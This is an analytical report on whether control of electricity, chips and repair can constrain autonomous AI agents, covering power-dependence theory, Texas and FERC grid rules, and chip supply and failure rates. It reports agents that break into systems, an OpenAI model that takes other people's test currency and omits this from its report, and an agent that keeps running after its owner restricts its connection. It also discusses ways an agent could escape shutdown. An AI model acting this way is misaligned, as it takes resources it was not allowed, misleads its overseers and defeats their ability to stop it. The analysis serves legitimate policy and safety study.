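# Whether Human Control of Energy, Hardware and Maintenance Can Constrain Autonomous AI Agents

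## What an AI agent needs in order to run, and who supplies it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act as well as answer. It opens web pages, writes and runs programs, sends email and sometimes spends money, working for hours or days with little or no human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something the developer chooses, separately from the agent's ability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised in the background.

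AI agents run on machines that use electricity, wear out, take up space and cost money. People and companies own practically all of these machines. This suggests that suppliers can control agents without understanding how the models work, by withholding what the agents need, charging more for it, or refusing to let agents hold it. Such control is difficult because software can copy itself, earn money, and keep running after the person who started it has lost interest. How much control suppliers have depends on what an agent needs and how many other suppliers could provide it.

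### The parts and their suppliers

An AI agent needs a model, which consists of weights, a file of numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, a process called inference. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access by the token (a word or part of a word). Others publish their weights for anyone to download. The agent also needs an ordinary program that passes instructions to the model, stores its notes and carries out the actions the model outputs. This program is small and costs almost nothing to copy.

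| Input | What it does for the agent | Who controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make up the model itself | The developer, or anyone with a downloaded copy |
| Surrounding program | Passes on instructions, keeps notes, operates tools | Whoever set the agent up |
| Chips | Carry out inference | Cloud companies and AI developers; for small models, any owner of a decent computer |
| Electricity | Powers and cools the chips | Utilities, grid operators, data-centre owners |
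| Network | Links the agent to tools, customers and often to its own model | Internet providers and hosting companies |
| Storage | Holds weights, notes and passwords between sessions | Hosting companies, or the owner of the disk |
| Accounts | Give access to email, shops, code sites and model providers | The platforms that issue them |
| Money | Pays for the rest | Banks and card companies, or whoever holds the key to a wallet |

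A wallet here is an account for digital money, controlled by whichever person or program has its secret key. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's costs into inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Electricity and repairs are not listed separately because an agent that rents its chips pays for both through the rent.

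Some models need much scarcer hardware than others. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that the smartest current models need massive data centres to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a smaller model, with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights), across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a page of text every half hour. An agent can therefore depend less on data centres if it runs more slowly and uses a less capable model, though at that speed it would get very little done.

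### Who pays, and who knows

Most agents run for an owner who pays the bills. The owner is usually also the principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for it. Qu and colleagues call such agents "resource-dependent", meaning that a human sponsor provides the accounts, compute (processing capacity) and means of payment, and can shut the agent down by stopping the program or revoking its passwords.

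A self-funding agent covers its running costs from its own income. Qu and colleagues set the threshold at expected revenue that at least equals operating cost. They call an agent self-sovereign only if it also moves or copies itself between hosts and adapts without a human sponsor. People have begun trying to build such agents. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an experiment called Automaton gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, charges all its costs to that wallet, and ends when the balance reaches zero.

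On another platform, iLands, agents have token budgets that every action draws on, and some of them email strangers to ask for work. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen such emails to the news site Futurism in six weeks. One agent, "Yun", reported no orders in 26 days. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin ordered a two-page text from another, "Pip", for $50. An agent that runs out of tokens only pauses, keeping its memory, until it gets more, and people can give it tokens.

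Most of these projects still depend on a person. For Running Unattended, a business that an AI operates in public, a human opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card because an AI cannot legally do the banking. The business had no revenue by the end of its second day. An agent in this position tries to cover its own expenses through accounts that someone else can close.

When an agent runs without its owner's knowledge, or after the owner has gone, somebody still pays for the electricity. The security firm Symantec caught a malicious agent that hijacked exposed AI systems and used them for further attacks, while the victims covered the computing and token costs, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News he worries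 more generally that an agent could arrange its own hosting, then either pay for it or run at the expense of people who do not know it is there, so that nobody is in a position to unplug it.

An operator may also know only part of what its agents are doing. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that probed a map service's protected systems to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of other firms' models and that some agents had browsed in unintended ways. The operator had every means of stopping the agents, but a group of outside researchers, not the operator, revealed their conduct.

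The only example so far of an agent whose owner has vanished was staged. A hobbyist left a letter on a computer telling several models that its owner had died. One of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, opened a wallet, entered online contests for AI-made work and earned about $5, according to Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền*. It still relied on cloud services and billing accounts, and a payment problem at Google Cloud took down some of its backups. Soha reports that the agent rerouted its traffic and ran for 13 more hours after the hobbyist restricted its connection, but OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that cutting the connections stopped it. Either way, the owner was alive and watching. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), a guide to the year's incidents, reports that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems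 and broken out of containment, but lists full escape as still hypothetical.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Resource dependence is an agent's need for inputs that someone else controls. The idea comes from the sociology of human relations. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group simply has. The same person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means little until one adds over whom. Emerson placed power in the relation instead, and tied it to dependence:

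Pab = Dba

Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. This power equals B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B has invested in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can reach the same goals elsewhere, counting what B must give up to do so. Emerson specified only whether dependence rises or falls with each factor and left the exact function to be determined by observation.

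A compute supplier's power over an agent depends on whether the agent can buy compute elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent earns $20 a day and needs compute that costs $8. If only one company sells compute and it refuses to supply the agent, the agent loses its entire surplus of $12 a day. The company can therefore impose any condition that costs the agent less than that, such as a price of up to $20, a record of everything the agent does, or a ban on certain jobs.

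Now suppose five companies sell compute at $8, and switching between them costs the agent $3 in set-up and lost work. If one of them refuses to serve the agent, the agent loses $3 once. It does better to switch than to accept a supplier's condition that would cost it more than that. The agent still needs compute as much as before, but each supplier now has almost no power over it.

The five suppliers could have as much control as a single seller, but only if all of them impose the same condition. If four demand proof of the customer's identity and the fifth charges $11 a day without asking for it, an agent that earns enough can avoid the check by paying an extra $3 a day. The strongest models have few possible hosts, so their situation is closer to the single-seller case, while small downloadable models have far more than five possible suppliers.

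Emerson also described how an unequal relation can become more equal. The weaker party can come to need less, as when an agent switches to a smaller model, or find other sources, as when it opens an account with a second host. The stronger party can come to need the weaker one more, as a cloud company would if agents became a large part of its income, or lose its own alternatives, typically because the weaker parties combine. An agent that depends on an input today may therefore not depend on it later.

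Emerson was writing about people and groups, but the relation also applies to software, with one complication. A company can switch off a server without any response from the program on it, but threatening to do so changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent takes the threat into account. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying agents and holding them liable, argues that this requires very little of the agent, which need not fear anything or care about its own existence as long as it can recognise that it will fail at its goal without resources. That seems right for agents that plan well, but much less obviously so for one that loses track of its budget halfway through a task.

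### Cutting off, pricing and deciding who may own

"Controlling" a resource can mean any of three powers, which different people often hold. For example, a utility can disconnect a building, a regulator sets the building's electricity tariff, and a legislature decides who may own the building.

Cutting off supply is the bluntest way to stop an AI agent. It works on any program, whether or not the program cooperates, but somebody has to know which machine or account to cut off. Trusted execution environments make that harder to find out. These are sealed parts of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that they can conceal a program along with its inputs and outputs. The operator can still turn off the whole machine, but may have no reason to do so.

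Raising the price doesn't require identifying agents, because every buyer pays it. A higher price most constrains an agent that funds itself, which has to find the extra money, and hardly affects an agent whose victims pay for its compute. It also affects harmful and useful agents equally if they use the same amount of compute.

*How to Count AIs* makes a good case for considering who may own things alongside electricity and chips. Much of economic life depends on licences, trademarks and rights of access, so legal permission is itself a resource. The paper proposes letting agents hold property through a special kind of company, partly so that courts could take the property away when the agents do harm. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) asks who should own the agent, and suggests that where nobody can trace its maker, ownership could go to the first party to gain decrypted access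 and take custody.

Rules of this kind work best where a registrar or a bank stands between the agent and the asset. Cryptocurrency may involve neither. Allen and colleagues note that users can create accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves. Even if a court rules that the money in a wallet belongs to somebody else, the program with the key can keep spending it.

### Why an agent would go after resources

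AI agents often try to keep running because somebody told them to. Automaton is designed to pay its own running costs, and so, more or less, are the agents on iLands. In the experiment with the dead owner, the letter did not order the models to survive. But the hobbyist who ran it had also told them that they needed nobody's permission, as OhmyNews reports, and ran them inside a program designed to let an agent schedule its own work and rewrite its own code. By the hobbyist's account in Soha, three other leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, declined to carry on independently in a similar situation, so whatever led Gemini 4 Neon to do so is not common to all capable models.

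Training is another reason an agent may take resources it was not given, because developers reward models for finishing tasks, and a task may need something the agent does not have. In June 2026, an OpenAI model still in internal training was assigned to put code on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which charges a fee in test currency. OpenAI had not given it funds, asked it to acquire any, or permitted it to use anyone else's. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model used publicly known recovery phrases to reach 362 addresses, found one with enough currency, spent it and left this out of its report. The currency was worthless outside testing, and the model had recognized this in its reasoning. Vishal Misra of Columbia University made a similar point to Gulf News, saying that the OpenAI agents that broke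 into the AI company Hugging Face in July "did exactly what they were trained to do."

An older argument does not depend on any particular training. Steve Omohundro gave it in a 2008 lecture, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would play no more games if someone turned it off, and could play more and better ones if it had more space, time, energy and matter. The same is true of almost any goal, so a sufficiently powerful system would try to acquire these things unless its designers took great care. *How to Count AIs* adds that an agent can turn more compute into more copies of itself, longer reasoning and more memory, whereas a person can use only so many meals. Omohundro's argument assumes a system that consistently picks whatever serves its goal best. Training can produce something else, as with the models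 that declined to outlive their supposed owner.

Selection could produce the same result without any agent reasoning about resources. *How to Count AIs* describes how a company run by agents that squander its assets can no longer buy the compute they run on and stops operating, while thriftier companies continue. The effect compounds if the survivors also multiply. Automaton has this built in, since a profitable agent can spend part of its profit on a copy with its own wallet. A thousand agents could start with no tendency toward thrift or waste, and after enough rounds most of those still running would descend from the few that happened to earn more than they spent. In such a population, suppliers' prices and refusals both restrain individual agents and determine which kinds of agent become common, so a rule that is easy to evade will, over time, fill the market with agents that evade it.

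## Electricity supply as a means of control

A chip stops within a fraction of a second of losing power, so electricity is the most obvious input to cut off. But a switch far from the chip also turns off much other equipment, and a data centre with its own generators may keep running after the utility disconnects it.

### From the grid connection to the chip

A large data centre draws electricity from the high-voltage transmission network through its own substation. A grid operator balances supply and demand across that network. ERCOT does this for most of Texas, and PJM for a region from New Jersey to Illinois. Grid operators mostly do not own power lines, so to reduce demand they instruct the utility that owns the line to open a circuit breaker. Inside the site, electricity passes through the owner's main switches and then through batteries, which carry the load for a few minutes while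 diesel generators start if grid power fails. Power strips in the server racks deliver the electricity to the machines.

| Where the cut happens | Who can make it | What loses supply |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission network | Grid operator, through the utilities | Whole sites or districts |
| Substation or local line | Utility | One large site, or every customer on the line |
| Main switches, including backup supply | Data-centre owner | A building or hall |
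| Rack | Data-centre staff | Typically a handful of servers |
| Server | Whoever administers the machine | Every program on that machine |

The batteries and generators are on the customer's side of the utility's breaker. The utility can therefore cut off grid power, but only people inside the site can stop the computers immediately.

Cutting the power would rarely be the first step, because a company that wants to stop one customer's agent can end the program or close the account. Cutting the power matters when these commands fail, for instance because an agent has taken over the software that manages the servers. Staff usually switch off racks and servers remotely. If the agent also controlled the network they use to do this, somebody would have to open a breaker by hand.

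### Disconnection law in Texas

In February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, millions of Texas households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running, according to a 2025 report in the trade publication Utility Dive on a state law meant to prevent a repeat. The law, *S.B. No. 6* (Texas Legislature, 2025), says that before connecting a customer at transmission voltage, a utility must have a procedure for cutting that customer's demand and any equipment the procedure needs. The procedure is for "firm load shed", the forced cuts that a grid operator orders when generation cannot meet demand. The requirement applies to customers who connect after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities.

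The statute sets no minimum size for this duty, although Utility Dive reported that it starts at 75 megawatts (MW). That figure comes from other parts of the law. The state's connection standards apply above 75 MW, unless the Public Utility Commission of Texas decides that a lower threshold is necessary. The same figure is the minimum size for a paid service in which customers compete to sell ERCOT reductions in demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. Slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) separate the paid service from the compulsory cut-off in the same way.

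Customers above the connection threshold must also disclose any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the emergency services it can buy, it may have the utility order such a customer to start the generators or reduce its demand. The customer can therefore comply by starting its generators and keep its computers running.

On 18 September 2026, the commission adopted connection standards that were milder than those it had proposed in March. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach the milestones for switching on.

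The commission had been stricter with a single site two months earlier. The developer Crusoe wanted to put a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm where another data centre was already planned. Crusoe and Ensign, which will operate the site, argued that forcing all of it offline in an emergency was disproportionate. The commission disagreed, Utility Dive reported. The data centre must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a physical breaker if necessary, and under the arrangement it may not join schemes that pay it to shed load. ERCOT should give an hour's warning when it can.

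All these powers apply only when there is a problem with the electricity supply. S.B. 6 does not authorise ERCOT to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing. A state that wanted to stop an agent by cutting off a data centre's power would have the physical means to do so, but would need some other legal basis.

Refusing to connect a site is a slower form of control, which Texas has already used on a large scale. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connection, and ERCOT paused approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign, as of 28 November, that the pause had ended. The queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts (GW), about five times the Texas grid's record demand, although the commission's chair expects that much of it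 will never arrive. Such a pause limits the computing capacity agents could use in a few years' time but does not affect agents already running.

### Federal action in 2026

States regulate electricity sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. PJM proposed compulsory cuts in supply to large loads that did not come with matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

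FERC had already told six regional grid operators in June to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. Its working definition of a large load is a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts (National Law Review, *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). The definition excludes sites that share a location with a power plant. Major grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

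*RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a proposal from the grid operator PJM to connect data centres sooner if they accept power cuts under certain conditions and show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days, and the second would end it. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, proposes a service that cuts a customer's supply to zero whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has yet to approve these terms, and PJM has asked for several of its changes to start on 16 March 2027. The proposals would give grid operators a faster and better-tested way to cut power than most have today, but mainly for customers who choose a flexible service.

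The Department of Energy can act more quickly in an emergency. Before a snowstorm in January 2026, it told grid operators to use backup generators at data centres, factories and shops if a blackout seemed close, according to Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm*. In October, an emergency order authorised a distributor to direct large customers to use their own backup power, as Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. A data centre with enough generators can comply with such an order without stopping any programs.

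### Sites that make their own power

How long a site can run without the grid depends on its equipment. The batteries beside the servers last minutes, and larger ones can last hours. Diesel generators can commonly run for a day or two without a fuel delivery. Gas turbines can run for as long as the pipeline supplies them and somebody maintains them, so a site with enough turbines may use the grid only as a backup or have no grid connection. S.B. 6's cut-off duty applies to a utility's customers, so it does not cover a site with no utility connection.

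Emerson's account of dependence fits this case well. The data centre needs as much electricity as before, but it now has a second source, so the grid operator has less power over it. Some of that power passes to others, such as the pipeline company, the diesel supplier and the officials who issue environmental permits. The National Law Review reports that Texas stopped issuing such permits to data centres on 21 September 2026 and resumed in mid-November, while the pause on grid connections continued. Solar panels with batteries would also remove the need for a fuel supplier, but a 75 MW site running day and night would need a very large area of panels.

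Disconnection rules may encourage data centres to install their own generators. After the July order in Texas, Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that building a data centre beside a power plant now "essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to carry the site's load off the grid for a meaningful time. Talley called this an untested assumption, but owners have a clear incentive to buy generators, because shutting down a 260 MW site is expensive. ERCOT would then be able to disconnect the site from the grid but not to stop its computers.

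PJM's proposal would have a small effect in the opposite direction. It would let a retail customer subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with some exemptions. A larger campus could no longer use its own turbines to keep most of its demand out of PJM's accounts. PJM would know more about the site and could charge for more of its demand, but the owner would still control the turbines.

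Grid operators also have reason to be careful with sudden cuts, because generation has to match demand from second to second. When a very large customer disconnects, the rest of the system has too much power and must adjust at once. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) gives the example of Virginia, where more than 3 GW of data-centre demand was lost. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Texas regulators approved "ride-through" rules in July. Such rules make a site stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency, when its protective equipment might otherwise switch it to batteries. A grid operator that wanted to shut down many data centres would have to do so in stages, which would give agents and their owners some time to move work elsewhere.

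### What electricity costs an agent

Raising the price of electricity would not require disconnecting anyone, but electricity is a small part of what an agent pays for computing. Suppose a server with eight chips can run a large downloadable model and draws 10 kilowatts (kW). Suppose also, in round figures, that electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and each chip rents for $3 an hour.

Electricity: 10 kW × 24 hours × $0.08 = $19.20 a day

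Rent: 8 chips × 24 hours × $3 = $576 a day

Electricity makes up about 3.3% of the rent. If the price of electricity doubled and the host passed on the whole increase, the agent would pay about $595 a day. An agent that earned $600 a day would still cover its costs. The price of electricity would have to reach $2.48 per kWh, 31 times the starting price, to double the rent on its own.

Other assumptions change electricity's share but don't change the conclusion much. If cooling added 30% to the server's consumption, electricity would come to about $25 a day, or 4.3% of the rent. If chips were half the price and electricity twice the price, the share would be 13%, and doubling the electricity price again would raise the agent's costs by 13%. That could force an agent that was barely breaking even to shut down, but a profitable one would keep running.

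For someone who already owns the server, electricity is most of the daily expense, and doubling its price raises the electricity bill from about $19 to $38 a day. But the owner could rent the server out for hundreds of dollars a day, so an agent that does work of similar value is still well worth running.

The Southwest Power Pool's proposed service shows why grid operators rely on switches as well as prices. Its trigger is $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kWh. At that price, the server in the example uses $6 of electricity a day, about 1% of its rent, and no owner would turn it off to save $6. The service would still reduce demand because the customer would have agreed in advance to a cut at that price.

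### Cutting off a site to stop an agent

A 260 MW data centre could hold up to 26,000 servers of 10 kW each, ignoring cooling. If an agent runs on one of them, cutting power to the whole site at its breaker also shuts down up to 25,999 others and stops the work of everyone who rents them, so governments would hesitate to do it. Cutting power to a single rack affects far fewer servers, but the data-centre owner has to do it and has to know which rack the agent is using. The agent may also have moved by then, or have a copy in another building.

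An agent's weights, notes and passwords stay on disk after a successful power cut. The machine may be configured to restart the agent automatically when power returns, in which case a cut that lasts for one grid emergency only pauses it. Stopping the agent permanently requires keeping the power off, or removing its files and closing its accounts while it is paused.

Finding one server from its electricity use is hard as well. A server that draws 10 kW uses about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. Running all day, it would use 240 kWh, roughly as much as eight American homes, so a utility that looked at the meter could notice it in an ordinary house. It would be much less conspicuous in a workshop, a supermarket or an office block, and on the main meter of a 260 MW site it would be 0.004% of the total. The meter also records only how much electricity the customer uses,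 and a steady 10 kW could equally be heating, a cryptocurrency miner or grow lights.

The new rules apply only to much larger loads. FERC's 50 MW threshold equals 5,000 such servers, and Texas's 75 MW threshold equals 7,500. An owner might split a site to stay below a threshold. According to Holland & Knight, New York's grid operator has proposed counting loads together if they are within two miles of each other and closely connected on the network. This would cover a divided campus but not a few servers in each of a hundred ordinary buildings.

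Power cuts can therefore constrain agents that need whole data centres. Such sites are few, take years to build and cannot move, and PJM's proposed registry of existing large loads would make those on its grid easier to find. A developer that runs its strongest model at several sites could shift work between them, so the authorities would have to cut power to all of them and shut down any generators. Doing so would stop every agent that depends on that model, including one whose program runs on a cheap server in another country and queries the model over the internet.

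An agent that runs on a small downloadable model needs few chips and may need no more power than an ordinary wall socket provides. A utility can disconnect the house where it runs, but someone must first identify the house.

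## Chips, spare parts and repair

Only a few companies in the world can make advanced chips, because production takes a factory that costs billions of dollars and equipment that very few firms know how to build. Electricity is harder to restrict, since anyone with a generator and fuel can produce it, and a utility may never notice one server in a workshop. But chips last for years, so their makers have much more power over an agent that needs new ones than over one that already has enough.

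### Who makes the chips and who owns them

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes it. The foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print patterns, to make the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for chip designers, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives them for foundries. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) give figures for memory.

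| Stage | Largest suppliers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design, by computing capacity shipped | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | Oct–Dec 2025 | Voronoi |
| Foundries, by revenue | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Apr–Jun 2026 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Apr–Jun 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Ordinary memory (DRAM), by revenue | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | Jul–Sep 2026 | The Korea Times |

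The foundry figures cover all kinds of chips, including those that drive displays, so they probably understate the share of AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and elsewhere.

Some rivals are gaining on the leading chipmakers. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung brought chips made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did. According to Counterpoint Research, the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the ordinary memory market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. SK Hynix's share of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fell by 14 percentage points over the same year, but Samsung's rose by more, so those two South Korean companies and the American company Micron still supply practically all of it.

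Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is incomplete because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of capacity to unnamed "other" customers and does not count chips smuggled into China.

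### What it takes to run a model

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on only a few, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. The weights of the largest downloadable models come to about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, holds 141 GB. A server with eight of them has just enough room:

Memory: 8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

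Left after loading the weights: 1,128 GB − 1,000 GB = 128 GB

Seven H200 chips would hold 987 GB, slightly too little for the model. With eight, the model can use the spare 128 GB for intermediate results. That limits how many long tasks the server can handle at once, but it is plenty for one agent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes newer servers with 192 GB per chip, where six chips would be enough. Storing each weight in half as many bits would cut the requirement to four H200s but reduce quality somewhat.

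A cluster of 100,000 chips could therefore run 12,500 copies of such a model. To stop training, governments would have to watch a fairly small number of enormous sites, but to stop people from running a finished model, they would have to find individual servers.

Controls on new chips would also have to be extremely tight. The designers in Voronoi's ranking shipped the equivalent of about 4.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025. The H100 computes about as fast as the H200 but has less memory. If 1% of that capacity escaped these controls as H200s, it would fill more than 5,600 eight-chip servers every quarter.

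### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Barnett's paper *The Closing Window* considers how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. Its plan would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a set amount of computing power, but let people keep running existing models. It would therefore do little about agents that use models already in circulation, unless governments also monitored inference.

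Barnett rates a failure of the monitoring as reversible. If someone found a way to disguise a forbidden training run, governments could demand to see every program on the chips, or have inspectors confirm that the chips were off. Both options are expensive, but governments could use them as long as they knew where the chips were.

Losing track of chips already sold, or of the factories making new ones, would be difficult to reverse. Production is easier to track than chips already sold because few plants make advanced chips. Smuggled chips leave few financial records, and a country might hide its own chips at military sites that rivals are not allowed to inspect. Barnett thinks a government could bring hidden stockpiles back under control if it wanted to, but suggests that very wide dispersal of chips might be irreversible in practice.

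Barnett puts the release of a dangerous or autonomous model in the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a file is gone. Progress in training methods belongs in that category too. Estimates of how much it reduces the computing needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years at the slow end, or three in two years at the fast end. At either rate, even perfect records of large clusters would eventually be useless for preventing someone from training such a model.

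Ordinary business also scatters chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply may replace working chips because new ones earn several times as much per kilowatt. Other buyers will purchase some of the old chips. Fortune (2025) describes "distributed AI" networks that use idle chips in homes, offices and cryptocurrency-mining servers. Barnett proposes that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting from large data centres, which would keep the hardware where officials can find it.

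If a government lost track of existing chips but kept control of new production, the number of working untracked chips would fall as they wore out. The speed of the decline would depend on how often chips fail and who can repair them.

### How often the hardware fails

Most published failure rates come from training, because one faulty chip can stop a run that uses thousands. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of them. SpaceDaily quotes an annual failure rate of 9% from Meta's work on Llama.

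Lablup, whose software manages computing clusters, reports 17 failures in 55 days on a newer cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers. The cluster trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. Its failure rate was 0.22 per chip per year, compared with 0.17 interruptions per chip per year for Llama 3. The difference means little because there were few events and the definitions differ, but the newer chips show no sign of needing less attention.

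Much of this attention involves no physical repair. Ten of the 17 failures produced a fault code for which Nvidia's standard remedy is to restart a program, a chip or a server. Lablup's software retried failed jobs automatically, and a third of its 12 series of retries succeeded, compared with an eighth of manual recoveries. Automation still has limits, because some servers slowed down without reporting any error, and the operators noticed only when they compared training speeds. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

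Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois for 855 days. The average server was available 99.5% of the time, but when a job needs hundreds of servers at once, some are likely to be out of service. They estimated that large jobs would need 5–20% extra servers as cover. One fault took a server out of use for 23 hours. A memory error continued for 17 days because staff received no alert to reset the chip.

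The best available figure for parts that someone has to replace comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer.

That figure gives a rough estimate of the staff needed. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If 2–5% of them fail each month, technicians must repair 8 to 21 a day. At four hours per repair, that is full-time work for about 6 to 14 people. The site also needs electricians, guards and people to maintain the pumps and chillers, so the total is probably in the dozens. These workers depend on the manufacturers' repair shops and a steady supply of spare parts.

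### How long chips last

A widely repeated claim is that AI chips last three years at most. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to what looks like a paid interview with an anonymous expert and found better evidence against the claim. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

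The most careful data come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In its best-cooled cabinet positions, more than 95% of chips survived three years. After six years, the survival rate was above 90% in the coolest of those positions and above 60% in the warmest. The laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes an unexpected wave of failures from 2016 onward to corrosion in a single resistor on the circuit board. Chips that were farther from the cold air or more heavily used failed more often. Titan's chips drew less power than current ones, so current chips may not last as long.

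Some financial analysts estimate the useful life of AI chips at two or three years, based mostly on when it pays to replace them. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years. Neither figure matters much to an agent that cannot get new chips, because it would keep using old ones as long as they worked and earned more than their electricity cost.

### A server and a cluster with no repair

Nobody has left a modern AI data centre alone to see how long it would run, but the failure rates permit an estimate. It rests on these assumptions:

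- Electricity, network and cooling keep working.
- Software restarts whatever a restart can fix.
- Nobody replaces any part, and a server that permanently loses one chip stops, because the model needs all eight.
- Servers fail independently of one another, at a constant rate.

If a share *r* of working servers stops for good each month, the share still running after *t* months is (1 − *r*)^*t*. If IBM's figures apply to whole servers and half of the failures are permanent, *r* is 1% at the bottom of IBM's range and 2.5% at the top. If every failure is permanent, *r* is 5% at the top of the range.

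| Permanent losses per month | Running after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% | 55% |
| 2.5% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

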